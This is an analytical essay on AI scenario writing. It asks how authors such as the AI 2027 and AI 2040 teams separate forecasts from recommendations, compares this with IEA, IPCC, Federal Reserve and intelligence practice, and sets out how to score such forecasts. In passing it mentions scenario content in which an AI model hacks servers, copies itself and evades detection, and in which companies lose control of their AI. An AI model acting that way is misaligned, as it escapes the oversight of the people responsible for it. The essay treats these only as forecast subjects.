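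The institute's best idea was to get probabilities from people with no stake in the stories. It worked with Metaculus to publish questions about milestones in each future, which stay open until 2030 so forecasters can update their predictions as events unfold. But the probabilities of separate milestones don't give the probability of the whole path, or of what would follow if a government adopted a policy. The project's $5,000 prize went to the eight best commenters, so it rewarded good arguments rather than accurate forecasts. Policymakers also have to visit another website to see any of the numbers.

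### Did the Centre show that business as usual is impossible?

Carefully labelling a scenario doesn't stop a headline writer from making a stronger claim. The Centre for Future Generations titled the press release for its five scenarios *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*. The claim is based on significant change occurring in every scenario examined. In the study itself, the Centre more cautiously calls non-disruptive scenarios "unlikely", though it also says that "there is no business-as-usual scenario".

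The scenarios don't justify calling an outcome "impossible", because CFG chose them in a way that includes few uneventful futures, however probable they are. It started with factors that could change major policy decisions, then discarded combinations that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. CFG says it left out one possibility, powerful open models that nobody misuses on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and it wanted a manageable number of scenarios.

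One ending, "A bright winter", comes close to business as usual. In it, a huge training run disappoints in 2027, AI shares crash, and the slower pace gives most people time to adapt. By 2029, people increasingly see AI as "just another tool in society's toolkit". Life has still changed, since coding assistants, research tools and digital companions each have tens of millions of users. The press release doesn't define business as usual, so it's unclear whether this ending counts.

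The Centre's better argument is that the AI of 2025 could already change society without further breakthroughs. That may well be true, but the evidence would come from studies of how people use AI, and ten invented futures add none. "None of our ten AI futures is business as usual" would have been an accurate headline and nearly as striking.

The release also includes recommendations that governments acquire more technical expertise, make policy faster and improve their foresight, so an exaggerated forecast appears on the same page as the recommendations it makes seem more urgent. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by presenting the stories alone and referring readers to the full study for policy advice. But many more people read press releases than either document, so the release needed the strictest wording of the three.

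### What the International Energy Agency leaves to its readers

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, labels its scenarios more systematically than anyone in AI does. Its *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026) divides the main scenarios in the latest *World Energy Outlook* (November 2026) into exploratory ones, which start from a set of policies, and normative ones, which start from a goal.

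Of the two main exploratory scenarios, the Current Policies Scenario includes only policies firmly in place by August 2026, and the Stated Policies Scenario adds concrete proposals and official strategies. IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) illustrates the difference with Japanese cars. Under an existing standard, new cars should use about 4 litres of fuel per 100 km by 2030. The Current Policies Scenario holds them at that level afterwards, while the Stated Policies Scenario assumes that Japan keeps tightening the standard and reaches about 3 litres in 2050.

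The best-known normative scenario, Net Zero Emissions by 2050, is named after its target, so few readers will mistake it for the IEA's expectation. The IEA first produced it for the organisers of the 2021 climate summit, who had asked what limiting warming to 1.5°C would mean for energy. The IEA can therefore describe the path without claiming the goal as its own. It also updates the path every year. In the 2024 edition, warming peaks just below 1.6°C before falling back, and in the 2026 edition it peaks just below 1.7°C. From these updates, readers can see how far the world has drifted from the path.

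The IEA says that none of its scenarios is a forecast. Its two exploratory scenarios differ in which policies they count, not in how likely the IEA thinks they are. In the 2025 edition, oil demand in 2050 was about 113 million barrels a day under current policies and 97 million under stated ones. When the host of a podcast from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy asked Tim Gould, the IEA's chief economist, about that edition, Gould said that "we're delegating that choice to the reader". Asked directly which scenario looked closer to the real world, he offered "a very safe answer" about the benefits of having several. An oil company or a finance ministry therefore has to decide for itself which demand figure to plan around.

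Readers interpreted the IEA's scenarios in ways the agency hadn't intended. When the Current Policies Scenario returned to the outlook in 2025, after being absent since 2019, several analysts and much of the media took it as a reversal of the IEA's earlier view that oil demand would soon peak. Dourian, in *IEA Outlook Revives Oil Demand Growth Debate Amid Rising Energy Security Risks*, points out that they were comparing two different scenarios. The previous Current Policies Scenario had oil demand reaching 121 million barrels a day by 2040, so the new version was a large downward revision. NCEA, an American energy think tank, nevertheless welcomed it as "a more realistic baseline" in *the return of realism in global oil forecasts*.

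When authors give no probabilities, readers look for other clues to what they think. Evans and Nam (2025) report in *IEA*, an article for the climate website Carbon Brief, that the International Energy Agency (IEA) restored its Current Policies Scenario under heavy pressure from the United States, which provides 14% of its budget. The agency placed the scenario first in the report and its data tables. American critics had been calling "business as usual" the likely scenario, and the new order seemed to support their view. Before publication, the IEA had warned that "business as usual" was a misleading name for a scenario in which new technology spreads more slowly than it has in recent years.

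Even careful journalists can present scenarios as expected outcomes. Evans (2026) clearly explains the assumptions behind each scenario in *IEA*, Carbon Brief's article on the latest edition, but also writes that the world is "on course for at least 2.4C of warming this century".

The IEA probably doesn't say whether its Stated Policies Scenario is too hopeful because calling it that would mean predicting that some of its own member governments will abandon their plans. An independent AI group doesn't have this constraint, so it can copy the IEA's scenario names and still say when it thinks a scenario is too hopeful.

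### The 2001 dispute over climate probabilities

In 2001, climate scientists argued about whether scenarios should come with probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published 40 emissions scenarios without saying how likely any of them was, and then projected warming of between 1.4°C and 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* that policymakers could do little with this range unless they knew whether 5.8°C was as likely as 1.4°C. He argued that if experts didn't estimate the likelihoods, people who knew less would. He also showed that the estimated chance of passing a dangerous temperature depended heavily on which scenarios and climate models he combined.

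Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal that summer. They argued that natural scientists can estimate probabilities from repeated measurements, but emissions depend on what societies choose to do, and nobody can repeat the century to measure how often societies make a given choice. They feared that probabilities would hide real uncertainty behind invented expert opinion. GO-Science makes a similar argument today, that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty.

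Schneider's prediction about users came true almost immediately. In a July 2001 paper in *Science*, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% chance of 1.7°C to 4.9°C of warming. They were experts and stated their assumption. Later users who treated RCP8.5 as the expected future had less excuse.

Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that a probability can look better founded than it is. But forecasters assign probabilities to elections and wars, which also depend on human choices, and their scores show that some do this much better than others. Most of those questions concern the next year or two, so this evidence supports putting probabilities on AI outcomes in 2029 more than on emissions in 2100.

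Their objection is strongest when the reader is the one deciding, since a minister can't use a forecast of her own decision. If the author gives the probability of adoption separately, the minister can ignore it without losing the rest of the forecast, and it remains available to readers such as investors.

### The Federal Reserve's dots

Numerical forecasts can still mix hopes with expectations. Four times a year, the officials who set American interest rates publish their projections for the economy. The March 2026 text, reproduced in Metals Mine's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections* (2026), describes them as the "most likely outcomes" for growth, unemployment and inflation, given each official's own "assessment of appropriate monetary policy". A chart called the dot plot shows the interest rate each official thinks would be appropriate, without naming the officials.

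Each dot is therefore a recommendation, and the growth and unemployment figures are forecasts of what would happen if it were followed. Suppose an official thinks the interest rate should be 3% at the end of the year, which would bring unemployment to 4.2%, but expects colleagues to insist on 4%, which would leave unemployment at 4.6%. The official submits 3% and 4.2%, despite expecting 4% and 4.6%.

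Much of the press treats the results as a forecast. Yield PRO's *Fed lowers benchmark interest rate* (2025) calls them the "consensus Fed forecast", even though it explains that the officials may have different policies in mind. McAlinden's (2026) headline, *Fed projects one 2026 rate hike as Warsh skips dot plot submission*, presents individual officials' views as a single institution's projection. Most reports quote the median, which also hides disagreement. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog (2025) noted that individual projections for one year-end rate ranged from 2.6% to 3.9%.

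Investors have some excuse for reading the Federal Reserve's table as a forecast. The people who recommend these rates also set them, so the rate they want is a fairly good guide to the rate they will choose. People who write AI scenarios have no such power. If five of them each described the world under their own favourite policy and published the medians, the result would look just like the Federal Reserve's table but give readers almost no information about what governments will do.

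In June 2026 the new Federal Reserve chairman, Kevin Warsh, submitted no interest-rate projection, so the Fed's chart showed 18 dots for 19 officials. Saphir (2026), in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*, reports that the omission pointed to big changes in how the Fed communicates. Withholding the projection prevents people from misreading it but leaves them knowing less about what the chairman wants. A second column would lose less information, because officials could give both the rate they favour and the rate they expect. AI scenario authors can do the same with policies.

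### Keeping advocacy out of the forecast

American intelligence agencies go furthest in separating forecasts from recommendations. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their analytic standards, forbids analysts from shaping an assessment to support a particular policy. Analysts may still forecast what would happen if the president chose a given option, but they leave the choice between options to others.

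The directive also defines words of probability numerically. "Likely" means 55–80%, for example, and "very unlikely" means 5–20%. The *AI 2040* team gives Plan A a 5–20% chance of being adopted, so an analyst who agreed would have to call its adoption very unlikely. Analysts must keep the likelihood of an event separate from their confidence in the judgement, and may not put both in one sentence. A reader who sees "we have low confidence that a treaty is likely" can't tell whether the treaty or the evidence is in doubt. Analysts must also explain when a judgement differs from an earlier one, which would have helped readers follow the changing dates of *AI 2027*.

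This separation requires one group of people to forecast and another to decide, so the people who understand a danger best may have no say in what to do about it. It is also hard for most AI scenario teams because they have only a handful of members, many of whom became forecasters to change policy. These teams could still ask outsiders to estimate the adoption probability, and promise beforehand to publish the answer. If the outsiders estimate 2% and the team estimates 15%, policymakers should see both figures.

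### Do disclaimers and numbers change what readers believe?

Experiments on fiction give little reason to rely on a general warning. Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio (2006) had students read short stories that contained false facts, then tested their general knowledge. Students warned about errors in the stories repeated the false facts about as often as students who weren't warned. In a later experiment, having students press a key whenever they noticed an error reduced the stories' influence on their answers but didn't eliminate it. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) found that readers adopted beliefs that matched a story about as much whether it was labelled fact or fiction.

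These experiments suggest that a disclaimer at the front of a scenario will help less than reminders inside the story, at the points where a reader might misread it. However, the experiments dealt with false facts rather than future events, and none tested a label like "this is not a recommendation".

The evidence for numbers is better, provided that readers see them. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people statements that used the intelligence directive's words. Some participants saw the meaning in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Others could click to open a table of meanings or hold the mouse over the word to see its meaning, and the rest had no guide. Participants' interpretations matched the official meaning 66% of the time on average with the numbers in brackets, and 32% without a guide. The table and the mouse-over text didn't help substantially.

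That is a problem for reports that put their probabilities in a supplement, as *AI 2040* did when it compared Plan A with the alternatives.

Numbers may also make officials more careful. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) gave national security professionals hypothetical decisions that described the risks in either words or numbers. Those who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. But when participants had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the poorest forecasters. A team that has never scored its own forecasts should therefore worry more about overconfidence in its estimates than about how readers will react to the numbers.

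Readers can still misunderstand a probability. Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes (2020) found that people who saw a candidate's chance of winning an election were more certain of the result than people who saw the expected share of the vote, and that some mistook one figure for the other. A forecast should therefore name the event beside its probability, or readers may take "72%" for the share of experts who like the plan.

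### A sample front page

The statement below uses invented numbers and is for an invented scenario in which the United States and China agree to limit AI training. It belongs on the front page, above the story.

| Line | Reason |
|---|---|
| **A Treaty on AI Training: What We Recommend and What We Expect** | Many people see only the title. This one has no date to mistake for a forecast and avoids "baseline" and "business as usual". |
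| The story that follows shows what we want governments to do. We do not expect them to do it. | It corrects both misreadings at once. "Not a prediction" alone would leave readers guessing what the authors do expect. |
| We think it very unlikely (10%) that both countries will have a verified limit on AI training in force by the end of 2032. Rao says 15% and Lindqvist 5%. | The number stands beside the words, because readers ignore tables they have to open. The named event lets anyone score the forecast later, and the separate figures show the disagreement that a median hides. |
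| Five outside forecasters, who had no part in the plan, say 4%. | People who want a treaty may overrate its chances. |
| If nobody acts on our advice, we see a 40% chance that a company loses control of its most capable AI before 2040. This allows for the weaker laws we expect anyway. | This is the default forecast that the IEA leaves out. Without it, readers will choose their own. |
| We think the treaty itself would lower that chance to 20%. We have little confidence in the size of this effect. | A policymaker needs to know what the treaty would change. Confidence has its own sentence, as in the intelligence directive. |
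| The story departs from our forecast at three decisions, on pages 9, 17 and 30. A note in the margin marks each one. | Reminders during reading probably work better than one warning at the start. |
| We invented the companies, the people and the exact months for the sake of the story. | Critics can leave these alone and argue about the claims. |
| The people who commented on drafts may disagree with the plan, the forecasts or both. | This keeps the contributors' views apart from the authors' own endorsement, which the Foresight Institute's wording blurs. |
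| We fixed the forecasts on 1 March 2027 and last changed the plan on 20 April. Page 40 lists every change. | A forecast fixed on a stated date can't drift to suit the plan. |
| To quote us in one sentence, please use this: "The authors recommend a treaty that they give a 10% chance of happening." | Somebody will shorten the document, and the authors can do it more accurately than a headline writer. |

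The last line should also go at the top of the press release. If an editor wants a shorter front page, the line about people who commented on drafts can move inside, but the 10% figure should stay.

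## Reading a mixed scenario and scoring it later

Few scenarios have a front page like that one, so readers usually have to work out what the authors expect and what they recommend. These six steps are in order because each depends on the ones before it.

1. Find what the authors say the document is for.
2. Find what they expect to happen if nobody takes their advice.
3. Locate the decisions at which the story departs from that expectation.
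4. Sort the important claims into default forecasts, recommendations, conditional forecasts and story choices.
5. Look up the probability of each branch, and ask the authors if they haven't published one.
6. Judge the advice.

People who start with the last step may argue about whether a treaty is realistic before checking whether anyone predicted one.

A link preview can mislead readers about a scenario's purpose. The preview for *AI 2040* describes it as "a detailed forecast and recommendation", although the front page puts the recommendation first. Readers should take the purpose from the document itself and check how much of the document that purpose applies to.

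The default forecast takes longer to find because the authors spread it over several places. On the front page, they write that they don't expect the company that wins the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down on its own to reduce the danger. If the race continues, they don't expect people to keep effective control of superintelligent AI. The probabilities, which favour continued racing over Plan A, are in a supplement, so someone who reads only the main story will miss the path the authors consider most likely.

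### Five dates around *AI 2040*

A reader who looks up when the team and its critics expect advanced AI will soon find these dates:

| Date | Event | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | Superintelligence | The recommended path, on which America and China make a deal in 2029 and keep it |
| 2030 | Superintelligence | The same story's default, in which nobody slows down |
| End of 2028 | Full automation of AI research | Kokotajlo's median in July 2026 |
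| 2027 | An AI that can replace a company's human researchers | The team's forecast in November 2026, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| 2040 | Full automation | The researcher Ege Erdil's median in November 2026 |

The 2040 date in the title is part of the recommendation. It is a forecast only if governments adopt the deal, and even then the date depends on when they choose to let AI advance again.

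The default date of 2030 was a forecast for Thomas Larsen, who led the project, but closer to a story choice for Kokotajlo. It was Larsen's median, while Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence will probably take less time than the story allows. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the team is uncertain about timing and wanted its scenarios to have different default years, and that it had "already" done 2027.

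Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's own median as the end of 2028, but that date is for AIs that do all AI research, which would come before superintelligence. The gap between 2028 and 2030 therefore doesn't measure how far he disagrees with the story.

Erdil gave the other 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. Erdil's date is the middle of a range of possibilities and requires no treaty, whereas the date in the title of *AI 2040* is the result of holding back a technology that could otherwise exist by 2030. Erdil and the *AI 2040* team therefore differ by roughly a decade on what happens by default, although full automation and superintelligence aren't quite the same milestone. An official who saw both dates in a briefing might wrongly think that Erdil and the team agree.

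New evidence should also affect the two dates differently. If AI progress suddenly doubled in speed, Erdil would have a reason to choose an earlier year. The date on the recommended path might not change, because the two governments would still decide when to end their pause, but they would have less time to agree to pause.

Erdil's median was 2040, but Erdil also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. The median therefore doesn't mean that governments have fourteen years to prepare, and a minister who shares it could still want a plan for an early explosion.

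The team's newest forecast creates a problem for the timeline in *AI 2040*, in which voters choose a policy in 2028 and the president offers the deal in 2029. If an AI that can replace human researchers arrives in 2027, both decisions come after AIs have begun to do AI research on their own. Lifland and colleagues therefore keep their recommendation but change its timing, now putting an industry-wide pause before the international agreement.

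Mowshowitz suggests that when dates are this uncertain, a plan is bad if it assumes the crucial events won't happen in 2027, or if it assumes they will and has no fallback in case they take longer. A treaty that nobody starts negotiating until 2029 would fail the first test, and an emergency pause with no rule for extending or ending it would fail the second.

### Agreeing with half of a scenario

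Vitalik Buterin, whose idea of agreeing on triggers in advance would let both camps sign the same deal, also explained why they talk past each other. In comments that Zvi quotes, he says that *AI 2040* and its detractors hold "totally incompatible worldviews" about how fast AI is advancing and how much it matters. He isn't confident that today's kind of AI is a normal technology, but if he were, he would side with the detractors. He also isn't confident that superintelligence is coming in 2030 by default. If he were, he would be closer to *AI 2040*. He would still think its plan naive, but he would consider every other option "naive squared".

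Buterin also criticizes the detractors for calling the plan naive about people's ability to coordinate while seeing nothing naive in assuming that the arrival of superintelligence will go well by itself. Their position makes sense if superintelligence isn't coming, but then their real objection is to the forecast. They should say so, because no improvement to the treaty would satisfy them.

Séb Krier instead attributes the split in people's reactions more to whether they most fear a takeover by AIs, companies or governments than to how seriously they take advanced AI. If he is right, two people could agree on every forecast date and still want opposite policies. Zvi replies that reactions obviously ought to depend mostly on whether someone thinks superintelligence is possible.

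The writer Ramez Naam objects to both the recommendation and the forecast. He calls Plan A a recipe for authoritarianism and the threat "made up". But he says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control and AIs plausibly inclined to do harm. Zvi doubts that any evidence would satisfy him. Still, Naam has named the forecasts his judgement depends on, so the authors can respond to them.

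Naam also shows how someone can reject a forecast and accept part of the advice. He favours independent audits of AI companies and more transparency, and *AI 2040* recommends far more transparency than companies practise now. Buterin has his own list of measures worth taking whether or not superintelligence is near, including secure hardware and better defences against pandemics. Zvi agrees these are good ideas but says they wouldn't be enough if superintelligence arrived.

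A reader could just as consistently hold the reverse view, accepting every date in the story but agreeing with a commentator called Yishan that China might sign a deal giving it equality in AI but would refuse one that locked in American superiority. That reader would share the authors' fears but expect their plan to fail as soon as negotiations began.

Someone can think a forecast is probably wrong and still follow its advice. Suppose Plan A would do four times as much good if superintelligence is near as it would do harm if it isn't. It is then worth adopting if the chance that superintelligence is near exceeds 20%, because 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1. If the good and the harm are equal, the threshold is 50%. Two people who both put the chance at 30% could therefore disagree about adopting the plan because they weigh its good and harm differently. Zvi notes that someone could defend Plan A by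 arguing that its downsides are small compared with its benefits, but he doesn't find this obvious.

### Scoring forecasts with probabilities

Events before the first decision point are the easiest to score, since the story hasn't yet assumed a policy that nobody has adopted. For yes-or-no events, the usual measure is the Brier score:

score = (probability given − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a treaty a 10% chance scores 0.01 if there is no treaty and 0.81 if there is one. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

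The AI Futures Project's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues later derived from METR's report. If their estimate is right, that forecast scores at least 0.92, close to the worst possible result. But events with a 4% chance happen one time in 25, so one bad score doesn't prove bad judgement, and readers should average a forecaster's scores over dozens of questions.

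Without probabilities, a record is harder to interpret. The annual State of AI Report ends with roughly ten predictions for the following year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, which is 48% correct, or 57% with half credit for those partly right. A reader can't tell whether 48% is good, because it would be far above the expected score if each prediction had a 30% chance of coming true and far below it if each had a 90% chance.

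### The grades for *AI 2027*

Most events in a detailed story have no separate probabilities, and nearly all of them will turn out at least slightly wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo therefore measured how fast the real world was moving through *AI 2027*. If a company's revenue took ten months to reach a level that it reached in five months in the story, the pace would be 0.5. In February 2026 they published these results, among others, for 2025:

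| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5%, up from 72% at the start |
| The leading company's annual revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much in October |
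| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | The leading American companies were within about two months of each other |

Overall, they put the pace at about 65%, and judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule. They admitted that some of these were easy. For example, companies already had written rules for their models' behaviour when the story came out.

The overall figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Giving each prediction equal weight would have produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They gave equal weight to categories instead, because they didn't think computing power should make up nearly half the grade. This less flattering method lowered the overall figure by up to 19 points.

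Lifland and Kokotajlo report two grades for the forecast of how long a coding task AI can complete, which METR measures by how long the task takes people. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central projection from the team's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the team's published graph showed, because the graph contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the graph, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the published forecast.

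If progress is slower than a scenario predicted, its dates can be adjusted to make a new forecast. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between about 32 and 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. After also allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the authors estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

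The grade then rose. In July, the authors added a note that the pace was more like 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70–90%. For the August grade, the team dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions and its late-2025 predictions about computing power. That makes sense if the aim is to measure current speed, but the dropped predictions included the SWE-bench score, a clear miss, so the February and August figures aren't strictly comparable. The team could have avoided this by also publishing a grade for the original set of predictions.

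By November, Lifland and colleagues said that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario, if METR was right. As late as August, a closely related measure had been far behind most of the others. The AI Futures Project attributed that lag to having overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. It thought AI's help had reached roughly the level it originally assumed only by late 2025. A measure that can go from far behind to well ahead in three months is too uncertain to count for much of the grade. METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

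*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from autumn 2025, found progress "roughly one month behind the scenario". About six months had passed since the scenario was published, so a one-month delay meant a pace of about 83%. A pace of 65% would have meant a two-month delay, so the two assessments were only about a month apart.

FutureSearch, which helped write the timelines forecast for *AI 2027* and so isn't fully independent, compared Anthropic's Mythos model with the story's Agent-2. In the January 2027 chapter, Agent-2 may be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. FutureSearch concluded that Mythos had not reached that level but found it easy to imagine a model reaching it by January 2027. The second judgment is a new forecast, so it shouldn't count in favor of the original before that date.

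The *AI 2027 Tracker* is more independent, since its creator, who works on AI projects in Hamburg, has no connection with the authors. AI agents gather evidence every week, a person approves each change of verdict, and every page shows the counterevidence and earlier verdicts. Readers can easily see when a verdict changed, but the person approving it still has to decide how closely an event must match the scenario.

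Summaries of grades can mislead as easily as summaries of forecasts. The blog Second Thoughts reported that leading AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction. One of the graders replied that 80% was an average of revenue, which was ahead of the prediction, and valuation, which had been behind it. Valuation had been moving at 44% of the predicted speed at the time of the grading, but was roughly on schedule a few months later.

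Readers also need to know whether other people would have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written jointly with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, analyses a survey of forecasts for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. Respondents also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. *AI 2027* overestimated the SWE-bench score too, but seems to have predicted revenue better than most respondents.

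The grading is weakest on politics. The overall pace is based mainly on benchmarks, money, computing power and research speed, so critics can fairly complain that it covers political predictions selectively. The February assessment had little politics to grade because the story's chapters on 2025 contain little. By August there was more. In the story, China's leaders merge their country's AI projects in mid-2026 and put a high priority on getting computing power. The team wrote that this "has not yet happened" and called the chapter more of a miss, but the miss appears only in the text and doesn't lower the pace.

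The team made one numerical political prediction, about a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI, and called it its biggest error. It then wondered whether it should have chosen a different measure, since AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier. The team may be right, but a forecaster who looks for another measure only after a miss will count too many predictions as successes. The team should keep the original miss in the record and apply any new measure only to later predictions.

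### Scoring branches nobody takes

If America and China never make a deal, nobody will find out whether it would have delayed superintelligence until 2040, so that forecast should count as void, neither a hit nor a miss. A bad outcome without the deal would support only the default forecast. It wouldn't show that Plan A would have worked, and a critic who thought the deal would collapse could still be right.

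Researchers can still test some of the assumptions behind a void forecast. Rodriguez and Cox report the team's claim that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. Researchers could check this against chip sales and electricity use. The first set of verification hardware would supposedly cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Engineers could build a prototype, measure its cost and pay a rival team to try to fool it. If it cost twenty times the estimate or was easy to fool, that would be evidence against the plan's feasibility, whether or not a president had proposed it.

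Other assumptions are only partly testable. The team predicts that under Plan A only 8% of Americans will be in paid work by 2036–37. Without the deal, nobody can check that figure, but economists can watch how quickly employers replace staff once AI can do a particular job. If that takes a decade, the 8% figure looks much less plausible.

An author who expects most of their conditional forecasts to be void should also make some with conditions that are more likely to be met. If ten independent policies each have a 10% chance of adoption, there is a 35% chance that none is adopted and all ten forecasts are void. A forecast conditional on a modest domestic law is more likely to be scored, and its score can give readers some evidence of the author's judgement on larger policies.

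### When a warning changes the outcome

Lifland and colleagues are asking companies to slow down. If companies did so because of the warning, that could keep the 2027 forecast from coming true and make it look wrong.

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the explanation that people heeded the warning is sometimes true, but it is always convenient for those who gave the warning. Before 2000, experts warned that computers would fail when the date changed, and programmers spent years fixing them. Very little went wrong. Supporters of the repairs took this as evidence that the work had been needed, but countries that had spent much less also had few serious failures. Comparing those who acted on a warning with those who didn't is one of the best ways to judge it. For AI, this might mean comparing companies that paused with companies that kept going.

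Forecasters can prevent most of the argument by defining the condition beforehand. "Substantial deliberate slowdown" could mean that the leading company halves the computing power it spends on AI research for at least three months. If that happens, the forecast is void from then on, but merely announcing a slowdown doesn't void it.

Readers can also score the months before a slowdown. If companies paused in June 2027, readers could still check whether AI had sped up research that spring as much as the team's model predicted. A much smaller speedup would count against the forecast despite the later pause.

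Publishing the probability both with and without the condition also helps. An author might see a 55% chance of the new AI in 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it (invented figures). The forecast without the condition is then 0.8 × 55%, or 44%. A slowdown would void the 55% forecast, but the 44% forecast would still be scored, because it already includes the chance that people heed the warning. An author who publishes only the 55% and attributes every miss to a successful warning has no track record.

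### A score sheet for *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* starts in 2026, and its first big departure from the forecast comes with the 2028 election and the deal that follows. Readers can therefore check its claims about 2026 and 2027 directly against events, because little changes in those years apart from modest reforms such as the AI Transparency Act.

| Claim | When to check | What would count as a miss |
|---|---|---|
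| Congress passes a transparency law for AI companies | End of 2027 | No federal law that makes them disclose more about their AI |
| Congress passes nothing that seriously changes the race | End of 2027 | A law that limits training or the automation of AI research |
| The leading company doesn't slow down alone to reduce the danger | End of each year until a deal | It slows down for several months while its rivals continue |
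| AI research isn't fully automated in 2027 | End of 2027 | A company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AIs |

The law's name is a story choice, so a bill with another title would still count. The last claim is also partly a story choice, because the team picked a default year different from the one in *AI 2027*. If AI research is fully automated in 2027, the story will have been wrong, but Kokotajlo had already said that the story's timeline was longer than his own. It would be fairer to score the dated forecasts that he and his colleagues published under their own names.

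As of December 2026, none of these claims has reached its final date. Within three weeks of the story's publication, AI company employees released a letter asking for a way to slow down, which is more political activity than the story would lead readers to expect. But the letter wasn't a law, so it is only a small sign that the second claim may fail.

The score sheet should list Kokotajlo's later view, that serious regulation would realistically come before a deal, as a separate forecast dated 3 August. If Congress passes a strong law in 2027, the August revision will look better, but the July story will still count as a miss.

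The team might also be partly responsible for such a law, given its August proposals for domestic regulation and Kokotajlo's Senate testimony. The forecast that Congress would do little assumed that nobody acted on the team's advice. The second claim should be void if the law closely follows those proposals and its sponsors cite them, but it should count as a miss if Congress was already drafting something similar before August.
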